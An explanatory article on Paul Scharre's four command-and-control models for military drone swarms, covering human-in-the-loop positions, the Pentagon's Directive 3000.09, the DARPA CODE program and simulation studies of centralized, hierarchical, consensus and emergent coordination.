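# Paul Scharre and CNAS on command-and-control models for drone swarms

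## Who Paul Scharre is and why commanding many drones is a problem

A drone swarm is a group of drones, in the air, on land or on water, that coordinate their actions with one another rather than each being steered by its own pilot. Command and control, or C2, is the military term for how a commander's decisions reach forces and how information comes back. Swarms make this harder because no one can steer fifty aircraft at once. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, has set out four ways to coordinate the drones: centralized control, hierarchical control, coordination by consensus and emergent coordination.

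Scharre first served as an infantryman in the US Army's 75th Ranger Regiment. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, he describes being on a mountain in Afghanistan with a sniper team in 2004 when a girl of five or six circled their position and reported it to Taliban fighters by radio. The laws of war set no age for combatants, so on his reading it would have been legal to shoot her, but nobody on the team considered it. He writes that a machine instructed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her.

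By 2009 he was a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he spent most of his time getting more drones to commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan. That year Air Force planners envisioned aircraft that by 2047 could make a combat decision in micro- or nanoseconds, and they asked for guidance on whether a machine should have that authority. The Pentagon had no policy on this. Scharre helped write a 2011 roadmap that kept lethal decisions under human control "for the foreseeable future". In November 2012 the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Scharre had led the group that drafted it, so he is partly assessing his own work when he assesses that policy.

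Scharre joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, in 2014. He became director of its technology and national security program in 2017. In April 2021 he became vice president and director of studies (CNAS, 2021). He is now executive vice president, according to CNAS's *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (2025) and his CNAS staff biography, *Paul Scharre*.

His work on swarms dates from his first year there. Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, a CNAS report of that October, set out to preserve US military dominance. His reasoning was competitive. Much of the technology behind swarms would be widely available, so the advantage would go to whichever military first worked out the doctrine, training and command structures for using them. In its announcement of the report, CNAS (2014) listed four of his recommendations to the Defense Department:

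- field autonomous boats that swarm to protect US ships from fast attack craft;
- pay for multi-year experiments in swarming and in controlling many vehicles together;
- look into low-cost swarming aircraft;
- experiment with amphibious robots for reconnaissance and for clearing mines from beaches.

Only the boats were something to field. The rest was a research program, which fits how little anyone then knew about commanding a swarm.

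In early 2015 Scharre presented the argument in a six-part series for *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine on national security. *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) explains what a swarm is and why a military would want one, and *Commanding the Swarm*, also published in March, covers control. His book *Army of None*, published three years later, discusses the four models briefly in its first chapter, but its larger subject is how far people should let machines make the decision to kill.

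### Why one crew per drone does not scale

By 2011 the Defense Department had more than 7,000 drones, most of them small enough to launch by hand. The large ones needed many people to run them, despite being called "unmanned". Scharre says a single Predator or Reaper "orbit", meaning round-the-clock coverage of one area, takes seven to ten pilots and twenty sensor operators, plus scores of analysts to sift the data. Fifty orbits would take 1,350 to 1,500 people, not counting the analysts.

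A small drone that stays up for an hour needs no shifts of pilots, so these figures do not carry over directly to a swarm. But under remote control, the number of people still rises in proportion to the number of aircraft, and a cheap airframe saves little if it needs an expensive human. This holds even when the flying is automated. Operators of the Air Force's Global Hawk and the Army's Gray Eagle direct their aircraft by keyboard and mouse while software handles the flight controls, yet when Scharre wrote, each aircraft still needed its own operator for anything but the simplest missions.

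Remote control also depends on a radio link. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan generally could not jam the US military's links, but a major state almost certainly could, and radio travels poorly under water. Remote control is slow too, because each drone has to wait for its own operator to notice a change and respond.

The problem of commanding many drones has grown more pressing since. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which is due to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

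Scharre's solution is mission-level command, in which a person gives the group a goal and the machines work out the individual tasks. He watched an early version at Camp Roberts in California, where researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School flew ten drones against ten in a mock dogfight with simulated shots. Each side's commander picked a behavior for the whole group (wait, follow, attack or land), clicked to start it, and then mostly watched. The Navy had shown something similar with five uncrewed boats on the James River in Virginia in August 2014. A human controller designated a suspicious vessel, and the boats coordinated with one another to intercept and encircle it.

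Scharre describes swarming as in many ways the extreme case of commander's intent, the short statement of purpose that lets subordinates adapt when the plan no longer fits. He suspects that military organizations will find the engineering easier than giving up much of their control over how their forces carry out an order. There still has to be a way to decide which boat goes where, and each of the four models offers one.

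### A swarm and a mere mass

Scharre defines a swarm as separate elements that coordinate and adapt their movements so that a coherent whole emerges, and he distinguishes this from a "deluge". He compares a swarm to a wolf pack, which can do things that the same number of wolves hunting alone cannot.

By that test, the drones at Camp Roberts barely qualified. They stayed apart by keeping to narrow altitude bands, and they sorted themselves for landing, but in the attack each one went for the nearest enemy. All ten could in theory have chased the same aircraft. Scharre acknowledges this, calls it a terrible method for air combat, and notes that the researchers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In later demonstrations too, the number of drones in the air is not evidence of how much they coordinate.

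The definition builds on a sequence of four forms of fighting that Scharre takes from the strategists John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt: melee, in which each warrior fights alone; mass, as in the Greek phalanx; maneuver, in which several massed formations move separately and support one another; and swarm, in which many dispersed individuals or small groups fight as one. Each form needs more communication and organization than the one before. Scharre warns that a swarm falls back into melee if information stops flowing among its members.

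Robot swarms also differ from the ants and bees that inspired them, which evolved to swarm without a central controller. Engineers design robot swarms and can combine different kinds of machines in them and equip them with long-range communications. The question of command arises because a robot swarm ultimately works at the direction of a human.

Scharre claims four advantages for swarms: mass, coordination, intelligence and speed. He thought cheap, expendable robots could restore mass, which the US military was losing even as it spent more. Between 2001 and 2008 the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation, while the number of ships fell by 10 percent and the number of aircraft by 20 percent. Coordination lets a group do what its members cannot do alone, such as repairing a communications or surveillance network when some of them drop out. By intelligence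 he means pooling many observations. Drones that vote on what they have seen might identify or locate an object more accurately than any one of them, and be harder to fool. Speed comes from reacting to events without waiting for a person.

Mass is not a reason to prefer swarming in particular, because by Scharre's own distinction a deluge has it too. The other three advantages depend on the coordination working. In 2015 the support for them was mostly analogies with insects, a theory of military history and a few small demonstrations, and Scharre described military concepts for swarming as "largely unexplored".

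### In, on and out of the loop

Speed is the advantage that sits least easily with human control, because a person who has to approve each step sets the pace for the whole group. Scharre distinguishes three positions that a person can occupy, and he defines them by what the machine does after it has sensed its surroundings and settled on an action:

| Position | What the machine does | Scharre's name for it |
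|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Waits for a person's approval before acting | Semiautonomous |
| Human on the loop | Acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | Supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | Acts with no person able to step in | Fully autonomous |

All three already existed in weapons when he wrote. A human controlled the Predator. More than thirty countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision, for use when attacks came too fast for people to respond. The Israeli Harpy drone could search a wide area for enemy radars and destroy one without human approval.

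These positions apply to specific tasks. Scharre argues that calling a whole machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the task it performs alone. A self-driving car steers and brakes for itself, but a passenger chooses the destination. The human's position can change even for a single task. Scharre supervised his robot vacuum cleaner while he was at home but was out of the loop once he left. He treats the kind of task, the human's position and the machine's sophistication as three separate dimensions, so a machine's sophistication doesn't determine how autonomous it is.

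The same group of boats could keep their spacing with nobody watching, pursue a vessel under supervision, and hold fire until a person approved. Calling the swarm "autonomous" therefore leaves unclear whether a person must approve firing. After the James River demonstration, in which one boat carried a heavy machine gun that nobody fired, a Navy spokesman told reporters that a human is always in the loop for an actual engagement, but acknowledged that the demonstration had not examined how that would work.

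A human on the loop also has less control over a swarm than over a single aircraft. At Camp Roberts, the controllers would not take over a malfunctioning drone until it had left the others, because a human piloting it within the group could cause the collision that the software was avoiding. A supervisor may therefore be able to redirect the group but have no safe way to correct a single drone within it.

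### Directive 3000.09 and meaningful human control

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the three loop positions as its test. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or return to the operator for further input.

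The directive's main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Several classes are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or saturating attacks are also exempt if they target objects and not people. Another exemption covers supervised systems that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, which could clearly include some defensive swarms.

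The Defense Department's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS, another Washington think tank, made both points before the 2023 revision in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. The revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The confusion has continued. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, a department official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe practice, but the directive's text gives weapons without a human in the loop a route to approval.

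The rival standard in this debate is meaningful human control. It requires people to have real, informed control over each use of force, though its supporters and critics dispute what would count. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds both phrases ambiguous. It reports that US diplomats in 2016 defended the vagueness of the US phrase by saying that the right level of judgment varies with the situation. The two standards still differ when applied to a swarm. If a commander approves one mission and the drones then carry out forty separate attacks, the approval might well count as an appropriate level of judgment, but it is much harder to say whether it amounts to control over each attack.

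Just Security describes a case that is also hard to classify under the American definitions. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In the example, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator's original selection still covers what it does.

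The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary with his worry that a hurried revision might shorten testing or curtail the human judgment of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who handled the previous update at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he favored a law that put the human decision at the center.

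As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though it could have issued one without releasing it, so the January 2023 text is the one to use for now. The White House memorandum may indicate one direction a revision could take. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition without having to approve anything in advance.

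## The four models and what each gains and gives up

Drones that share a job need a way to divide it. In *Army of None*, Scharre explains why by comparing them to baseball outfielders, who settle among themselves which of them will catch a fly ball because it would make no sense for the manager to call out a name from the dugout. He got the comparison from Duane Davis, who designed the swarm software at the Naval Postgraduate School. Davis pointed out that two people can manage one ball by talking, but that this is harder with fifty people and fifty balls.

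In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) lists his four models from most to least centralized. They differ in who decides and in how much the drones must communicate with one another.

### Centralized control

Every drone sends what it knows to one central planner, which plans for the whole group and assigns each drone its task, like a baseball manager in the dugout. Because all messages run to or from the planner, the links need high bandwidth, meaning they must be able to carry a lot of data at once.

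A central planner can put the group's interest ahead of any one drone's. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) identifies this as the key advantage of central planning. The main drawback of central planning is that the planner must be working, able to communicate with every robot, and powerful enough to solve the problem for all of them. If it fails, the whole group loses its instructions, and an enemy who took it over could control the entire swarm. Scharre adds that detailed plans can be brittle in a fast-changing battle even when communication links are good.

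Centralized control suits orderly places with reliable communications. *Facultative Swarming* (Zhou and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of warehouses, where a central planner routes hundreds of mobile robots.

### Hierarchical control

In the hierarchical model, drones are grouped into squads. Each drone reports to a squad controller, and the squad controllers report to higher ones, as in an army. Each level turns the orders it receives into more specific tasks for the level below. No single computer has to plan for every drone, and a squad can respond to something nearby without waiting for orders from the top.

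Scharre groups this model with centralized control when he discusses the bandwidth that planning needs, and with the decentralized models when he praises "squad commanders" for moving decisions closer to the action. Both groupings are fair, since how centralized the model is depends on how much the higher controllers leave to the squads. Losing a squad controller strands one squad, while losing a controller further up can cut off several. The model suits large groups whose work can be divided into parts.

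The leaders don't have to be fixed in advance. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that build and rebuild their own hierarchy using only local communication. The robots choose a temporary "brain" robot to supervise part of the group.

### Coordination by consensus

This model has no leader, so the drones exchange messages until they converge on an answer by voting or by auction. Voting works for questions that need one answer for the whole group, such as which area to search first, and auctions work for dividing up jobs. In Scharre's fly ball example, each outfielder bids, the highest bidder makes the catch, and the others get out of the way.

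A bid can be much shorter than a full report of what a drone has seen, so Scharre suggests this model for drones with low-bandwidth links. But the model works only if enough of the messages arrive. In *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025), robots that could all receive one another's messages settled a majority vote in a single step. With a short radio range, each robot received only some of the votes, and one step was not always enough.

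Auctions have a similar weakness. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) describes a case in which two robots that cannot communicate take the same job, each expecting to do it alone. The auction always finishes in at most as many steps as there are robots, but the resulting plan can be poor.

A swarm that decides by vote can fail to agree. In *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Kelly (2025) simulated 36 robots that had to agree on whether a floor had more white or black squares, with a radio dead zone covering half the area. On a floor that was 53 percent white, robots that wandered at random under one voting method did not agree in any of 20 runs. With the dead zone in one continuous block, robots that mapped it and coordinated their movements around it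 reached the right answer in 13 of 20 runs.

On an easier floor that was 65 percent white, robots using a different voting method and a simpler form of this steering agreed on the wrong answer in 9 of 20 runs. That failure is harder to notice than a deadlock because all the robots agree.

### Emergent coordination

In the least centralized model, each drone follows simple rules about what is near it, and the group's behavior arises from those reactions, without a planner or a vote. Scharre's example is an ant colony looking for the quickest way to carry food home. Each ant leaves a scent trail as it returns to the nest and switches to any stronger trail it comes across. Ants on the faster route get back sooner, so their trail grows stronger and draws more ants, until the colony settles on the fastest route without any ant knowing which one it is.

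Scharre describes three ways for members of a swarm to communicate. Direct signaling means sending a message to the others, as when an outfielder yells "I got it!" or a drone sends a radio message. Co-observation means watching what the others do, which is how schools of fish and herds of animals stay together. Stigmergy means communicating by changing the environment, as ants do with scent and termites do when they build.

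Co-observation and stigmergy require no radio, so Scharre calls swarms that rely on them immune to direct jamming of their communications. But co-observation works only if drones can see their neighbors, and stigmergy requires them to leave marks for others to follow, which a drone in flight has no obvious place to put. Marks on a shared digital map could replace physical ones, but the drones would need a radio link to read them, and an enemy could jam it.

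Emergent coordination suits large numbers of simple drones with poor communication links, especially for tasks such as spreading out or staying together, where it matters little which drone goes where. The swarm can take many iterations to reach a good solution. Scharre also warns that it could be harder to control, because people may not be able to predict its specific actions. People disagree about how much this matters for armed swarms.

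### Two drones and two sites

An invented example, not Scharre's, shows how the coordination method changes the result. Two drones must photograph two sites, and each drone can visit only one. Drone A needs 2 minutes to reach site 1 and 9 minutes to reach site 2. Drone B needs 1 minute to reach site 1 and 2 minutes to reach site 2.

| Method | Drone A | Drone B | Total flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
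| Each goes to its nearest site | Site 1 | Site 1 | 3 minutes, but site 2 is missed |
| Auction, one site after the other | Site 2 | Site 1 | 10 minutes |
| Central planner | Site 1 | Site 2 | 4 minutes |
| Repeated bidding | Site 1 | Site 2 | 4 minutes |

In the simple auction, site 1 comes up first and B wins it because B is closer. That leaves A with the 9-minute flight to site 2. If site 2 had come up first, B would have won it instead, and the total would have been 4 minutes. The outcome depends on the order in which the sites come up, which has nothing to do with where the drones are. A central planner avoids this by comparing whole plans, but it needs all four travel times before it can start.

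Drones can reach the same plan without a planner by bidding repeatedly for sites. Each site has a price, and the drones can outbid one another. Getting site 1 instead of site 2 saves A 7 minutes but saves B only 1, so A keeps bidding after B has switched to site 2. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) explains that once no bidder would do better with another object at the current prices, the overall assignment is the best possible. A naive version can loop forever if several bidders compete for equally good objects without raising the price. The working version prevents this by making every bid raise the price by at least a small amount.

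The drawback is more messages and more time. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes a version of this auction in which vehicles communicate only with their neighbors and still find the best assignment. The upper bound on its running time grows with the cube of the number of vehicles, multiplied by the number of relays it takes for a message to cross the network. Doubling the fleet therefore raises the bound at least eightfold.

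### Choosing a model

Scharre compares the models on a few qualities that are hard to combine: a good plan, speed, predictability, low bandwidth needs, and resistance to jamming and other disruption.

Scharre seems to credit both ends of the range, centralized and decentralized, with speed, but of different kinds. Centralized planning may find a good solution sooner, since a decentralized swarm can need many rounds to reach one. This matters when one boat in a patrol breaks down and the group needs a new plan. Decentralized control reacts faster, which matters when a log drifts into a boat's path and waiting for a distant planner would only delay the boat's turn.

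Scharre cites the D-Day landings as an example of resilience. The scattered airdrop over Normandy wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but it left small groups of paratroopers all around the Germans, who found them nearly impossible to counter. However, the paratroopers were trained soldiers who understood the operation's purpose, so the example is stronger evidence for giving freedom to adapt to people than to simple machines.

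Scharre lists seven factors that should guide the choice:

- how intelligent the drones are compared with the complexity of their tasks;
- how much the planners know beforehand about the task and the surroundings;
- how much the surroundings, or the mission itself, change along the way;
- how fast the swarm has to react;
- how closely the drones have to cooperate to do the job;
- how good the links are, both among the drones and with people, in bandwidth, delay and reliability;
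- how likely a poor solution or outright failure is, and how bad the consequences would be.

Scharre's list of factors is useful as a set of questions, but it isn't enough to choose a model because he doesn't rank the factors or say what to do when they conflict. For example, poor communication links favor a decentralized swarm, but a commander might want the predictability of central control if the consequences of a mistake would be very serious.

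Robotics researchers were still trying to measure the trade-offs a decade later. *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) calls them "not well defined" and compares five control structures for covering an area. The researchers expected centralized control to do better on completeness, evenness and speed, and decentralized control to do better as the group grew or as robots failed. Their expectations are close to Scharre's. The study did not measure predictability, which matters a great deal to a military commander.

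### What the Camp Roberts trials showed about coordination

In the ten-against-ten dogfights, each drone followed a rule called Greedy Shooter, which sent it after the nearest enemy. The rule has the same flaw as sending both drones to the nearest site. Red won the first round 4–2, tied the second 3–3, and won the third 7–4. Both sides flew the same aircraft and software, so the scores can't show whether the rule was any good.

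Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) reports that Greedy Shooter had a 50 percent success rate in simulation. Georgia Tech researchers also had a method by which aircraft negotiated over which would take each target, but the article gives no success rate for it. In the April 2017 student contest, every aircraft had information about all the others, which it would not have in real combat. Kevin DeMarco, who led work on the simulator, cautioned that many machines running simple rules can make swarms "look more intelligent than they actually are".

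The Naval Postgraduate School team also tried an auction. Scharre reports that the drones still converged on a solution when up to 90 percent of communications within the swarm were lost, as long as some messages got through. A related paper from the team, *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments* (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016), makes this plausible. It presents two methods for spreading information reliably through a large swarm, with results from simulations and live flights.

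Still, a swarm that converges on a solution hasn't necessarily found the best one. The 90 percent figure also doesn't mean that the swarm could withstand a jammer that blocked all messages in one area. If nine messages in ten fail at random, a drone can resend a message until it gets through, but resending doesn't help in a dead zone like Kelly's.

The dogfights also mixed different kinds of control. A ground controller assigned the altitude bands, while each drone picked its own opponent. All the drones' messages went through a single Wi-Fi router on the ground, which shows that a swarm can spread its decisions among the drones and still depend on one piece of equipment.

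According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research*, the ARSENL team flew 50 aircraft together in August 2015 before turning to contests between swarms to develop more capable behavior.

### Mixing models and changing between them

Scharre thinks the best swarm would use more than one model. It would use bandwidth when it was available and otherwise fall back on decentralized decisions. It could also use different models for different phases of an operation or different kinds of decision.

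Scharre takes an example from software that plays real-time strategy games. Researchers built it in three layers: squad agents coordinated individual units, operational agents moved several squads and assigned their tasks, and strategic agents made decisions such as when to attack. In principle, he says, each layer could use a different model. Tactics could emerge from the units' own reactions, centralized software could direct the squads, and people could make the strategic decisions.

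Kelly tested part of this idea in the same thesis, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded. In his main simulation, 25 robots watched for events that appeared at random in a 100-by-100-meter area, mostly near the center. A robot that saw enough events around it stopped and became a leader, and robots that came within range joined its group. Once a minute the leader moved its least useful follower to a better spot. Robots with nothing to watch eventually left the group and went back to exploring.

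One setting controlled how readily leaders appeared. A leader appeared after one event in the "highly centralized" version and after three in the hybrid version. The decentralized version had no leaders.

| Version | Median wait before a robot saw an event | Messages to the operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 42.1 seconds | 10.0 |
| Highly centralized | 34.0 seconds | 4.6 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 seconds | 3.7 |

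The hybrid cut the wait by 37 percent compared with the decentralized version and by 22 percent compared with the highly centralized one. *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems* (Kelly, Soorati and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the hybrid's gain over the centralized system as 19.2 percent in its abstract, but according to its results, that figure is the centralized system's gain over the decentralized one.

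Kelly's explanation is that groups in the highly centralized swarm formed too early, around the first events the robots saw. These groups were often in the wrong place and took a long time to shift. The hybrid still needed leaders who could move followers. When Kelly took away that power, the wait rose to 45.9 seconds, slightly longer than with no leaders at all. The hybrid's advantage over the decentralized version shrank in larger swarms, to 26 percent with 100 robots and 14 percent with 500.

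He then let the robots adjust two settings as they worked: how readily they formed groups and how long they stayed in them. The median wait was 32.1 seconds, still shorter than in the decentralized version. Fixing the settings in advance, at values the robots had learned one at a time, cut it to 29.0 seconds. The wait was longer in the adaptive swarm because its first leaders scored well and spread their own settings before the swarm had enough experience. An adaptive swarm can thus do worse than one set up well in advance, though in an unfamiliar place nobody may know the right settings.

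These results support Scharre's view that a mixture can beat either extreme, but only for one task in simulation. Kelly acknowledges that he had no fully centralized system for comparison. His highly centralized version had several leaders with separate groups, which is closer to Scharre's hierarchical model. He also left to future work how communication limits affect the hybrid, although Scharre wants a swarm to change models when a link is failing.

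Zhou and Hunt address that change more directly. They propose robots that follow a central plan in good conditions and switch to local rules when the planner is overloaded, out of reach or possibly compromised. In their simulation, as the workload grew, the controller stepped down from the best available planner to a quicker, rougher one and then to local rules, and it stepped back up when the load eased. It avoided flickering between modes by waiting until an overload had lasted for several batches of tasks. This test was also limited, because it covered only computing overload and sampled running times and costs from earlier benchmarks.

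The switch is risky because if some robots have changed modes and others have not, neither the central plan nor the local rules can be relied on. Zhou and Hunt call this a "window of vulnerability". Returning to central control is harder still. A planner can order its robots to start acting locally, but it can't call them back once the link is gone, so they have to determine on their own when to reconnect. If they left because the planner might have been compromised, they first need a way to verify that it can be trusted again. Meanwhile, their position estimates drift and their information about which robot is doing which task diverges, so they have more to reconcile the longer they are disconnected.

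## Where Scharre finds room for human judgment

Each of the four models describes how drones divide up work. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre describes three ways a person can direct that work. Commanders might write a detailed plan and let the swarm adapt it as conditions change. They might set only a high-level task, such as finding enemy targets, and leave the swarm to work out how. Or they might change the swarm's goals, or the preferences of individual drones, to produce a certain behavior.

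With a detailed plan, commanders do most of their thinking before launch, using what they know then. If they instead change the swarm's goals while it is working, they stay involved but have little control over what any one drone does next.

If supervising a swarm is too much for one person, Scharre suggests two ways to share the work. Several people could each supervise part of the swarm, or they could divide the work by function. One person would watch the condition of the vehicles, another would set goals, and a third would approve high-risk actions such as the use of force. The third person could then concentrate on those decisions, but would still need to hear from the first if, for example, the drone reporting a target had a faulty camera.

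### How many drones one person can direct

Margaret Roth interviewed Scharre for the magazine *Army AL&T* and asked how many robots one person should control. In the part published as *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (2017), he distinguishes between directing individual vehicles and directing a swarm. Someone who tells each aircraft where to go, and gives it another task when it gets there, can handle only a single-digit number. He compares this to an infantry fire team, whose leader can manage three people but not 20.

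Scharre says a swarm's possible size is "basically limitless" if the commander gives one task to the whole group. The swarm could have 50, 100 or 1,000 members, and the commander would still be dealing with one thing. Scharre compares the swarm to small children playing soccer, who all follow the ball however many of them there are.

This is plausible for giving orders, but one person may still not be able to make all the decisions a large swarm might require. An order to search an area takes the same effort for 50 drones as for 1,000, but the larger swarm will probably find more things that someone has to judge. Scharre allows for this when he says the answer depends on the person's task and on how much the swarm has to report.

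The commanders in the Naval Postgraduate School dogfights had very little to judge once they had picked a behavior, and the winning commander joked to Scharre that all he did was push the button. The system also let an operator assign some drones to a smaller group with its own mission, but after that the operator only supervised.

Taking control of one drone in mid-swarm risked a collision. Scharre wants controllers to learn when to correct a swarm and when stepping in would make things worse.

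### Where judgment can enter under each model

*Commanding the Swarm* lists the forms of human control separately from the four models, without matching forms to models. Some of the matches follow from Scharre's examples, and the rest are inferences from how each model works.

| Model | Where a person can enter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Setting the task that the planner has to solve | Scharre |
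| Centralized | Approving the plan before the drones receive it | Inferred |
| Hierarchical | Making strategic decisions while machines run the lower levels | Scharre |
| Hierarchical | Taking charge of a single squad | Inferred |
| Consensus | Changing goals or preferences | Scharre, for swarms in general |
| Consensus | Setting what each job is worth in the bidding | Inferred |
| Emergent | Marking places as attractive or repellent with simulated scent | Scharre, for swarms in general |
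| Emergent | Fixing rules and limits before launch | Inferred |

Centralized control offers the clearest opportunity for a person to approve the swarm's plan, because the whole plan exists in one place before any drone acts on it. Approval becomes less useful the more often the plan changes. If the planner revises it every few seconds, the person must either hold up the swarm or approve plans without reading them.

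In a hierarchy, people can stay at the upper levels and deal with a few subordinates, as commanders do now. But they may not know how the squad controllers have interpreted an order.

Under consensus, a person can influence the outcome by changing the values used to calculate the bids. In an invented example, a drone's bid for photographing a site is the site's value minus the flight time in minutes. Two sites are each worth 10 points, and the drone is 2 minutes from the first and 9 from the second. It bids 8 for the first and 1 for the second, so it goes to the first. If the commander raises the second site's value to 20, the drone bids 11 for it and goes there instead.

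Assigning values to sites is a convenient way for a commander to express priorities, but it doesn't reliably keep drones away from a site. A drone might still go to a site with a very low value if every other choice scored worse. Keeping drones out of an area altogether requires a rule that no bid can override.

An emergent swarm has no plan for anyone to approve. Scharre suggests a person could steer a swarm with simulated "pheromones", making targets attractive and threats repellent. Every nearby drone may react to the same pheromone, whereas an auction usually assigns each job to only one drone, so the commander might attract far more drones than intended. This fits Scharre's concession that fully decentralized swarms could be harder to predict and control. Limits on area and time are probably the firmest control, since they don't require anyone to predict what the drones will do within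 them.

Whichever of the four models a swarm uses to coordinate, its drones could be required to have a person's approval before firing. But approval requires a communication link, and a bad link is one of the main reasons to choose an emergent swarm, so approval is hardest to get in the conditions that favor the least centralized models.

### CODE and the slow link

Scharre looks at this problem most closely in *Army of None*, where he discusses Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments, or CODE. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the program to let one person supervise a group of drones while an enemy was disrupting communications. It told developers to count on a link back to the commander of no more than 50 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997.

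A link of 50 kilobits per second is far too slow for the high-definition video that drones send now, but Scharre points out that approving a target requires much less data. An untrained person can recognize a truck or other military vehicle in a fuzzy image of 10 to 20 kilobytes (80 to 160 kilobits), which the link could send in 1.6 to 3.2 seconds. A person could therefore still approve or reject each target, as long as the link worked.

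The calculation shows that the pictures can get through. It doesn't show that one person can keep up with them. Suppose, again as an invented illustration, that a swarm sends 100 images of 20 kilobytes each and that a person needs ten seconds to judge each one:

- sending them takes 100 × 160 ÷ 50 = 320 seconds;
- judging them takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 seconds.

When the last image arrives, the person has judged only about 31 of them and won't get to the last one for about 11 minutes. CODE was meant for moving targets, so the image might be useless by then. It would take four people to keep pace with the link, so in this example human attention is a tighter limit than bandwidth.

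The result depends on how hard the decision is. If each image needed only a two-second glance, the link would be the slower part. In *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?* (2021), an interview with Metis, a German military research institute, Scharre says people can confirm very quickly that something is a tank or an enemy aircraft. Weighing the harm to civilians takes longer, though he says commanders can do this more deliberately by setting rules of engagement ahead of time. Such rules reduce the work during an attack, but they can't cover everything a drone will find near a target.

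Two videos about CODE differ on who approves an attack. In the first, from May 2016, the operator commands four groups of two to four aircraft and sends one group to search an area for air defenses. The aircraft divide the work among themselves and prompt the operator to confirm what they have found.

Confirming a target does not authorize an attack. The aircraft then propose a strike on a missile system they have identified with 90 percent confidence. They send the operator a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage, which shows a hospital just outside the affected area. They attack only after the operator clicks "Yes".

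In the second video, a person chooses the main target before launch. On the way, an unexpected high-priority target appears, and one of the two teams turns to attack it without further permission. The commander can intervene but doesn't have to approve the attack. Scharre compares the aircraft to a quarterback changing the play at the line, and the human to a coach who can call a time-out. By his definitions, a person is in the loop for the main target but only on the loop for the new one.

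DARPA's instructions to developers left both arrangements possible. The agency asked for enough targeting information to let the commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from Directive 3000.09. Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that the final decision rested with humans, "period". Scharre notes that this might not mean a human would approve every target. He concludes that the program seemed to allow for autonomous weapons, especially if jamming cut the link to the supervisor, though it was not necessarily meant to produce them.

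People could also move closer to the drones. DARPA's graphics showed relay drones connecting the group to a crewed aircraft farther from the fighting. In his slide presentation *Ground Robotics*, Scharre similarly proposes keeping people forward in crewed vehicles to "quarterback" large numbers of expendable robots. A shorter link should be harder to jam, but moving people forward gives up some of the safety that is one reason to use robots.

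### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

The CODE videos raise the question of what the person is there to do. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS report, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three roles people have in using weapons. As essential operators, they perform tasks the weapon needs to work properly. As moral agents, they judge whether using force is appropriate. As fail-safes, they can stop or change an attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

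His example of all three comes from the air war over Kosovo. On April 17, 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. A weapons officer guided a missile using the picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

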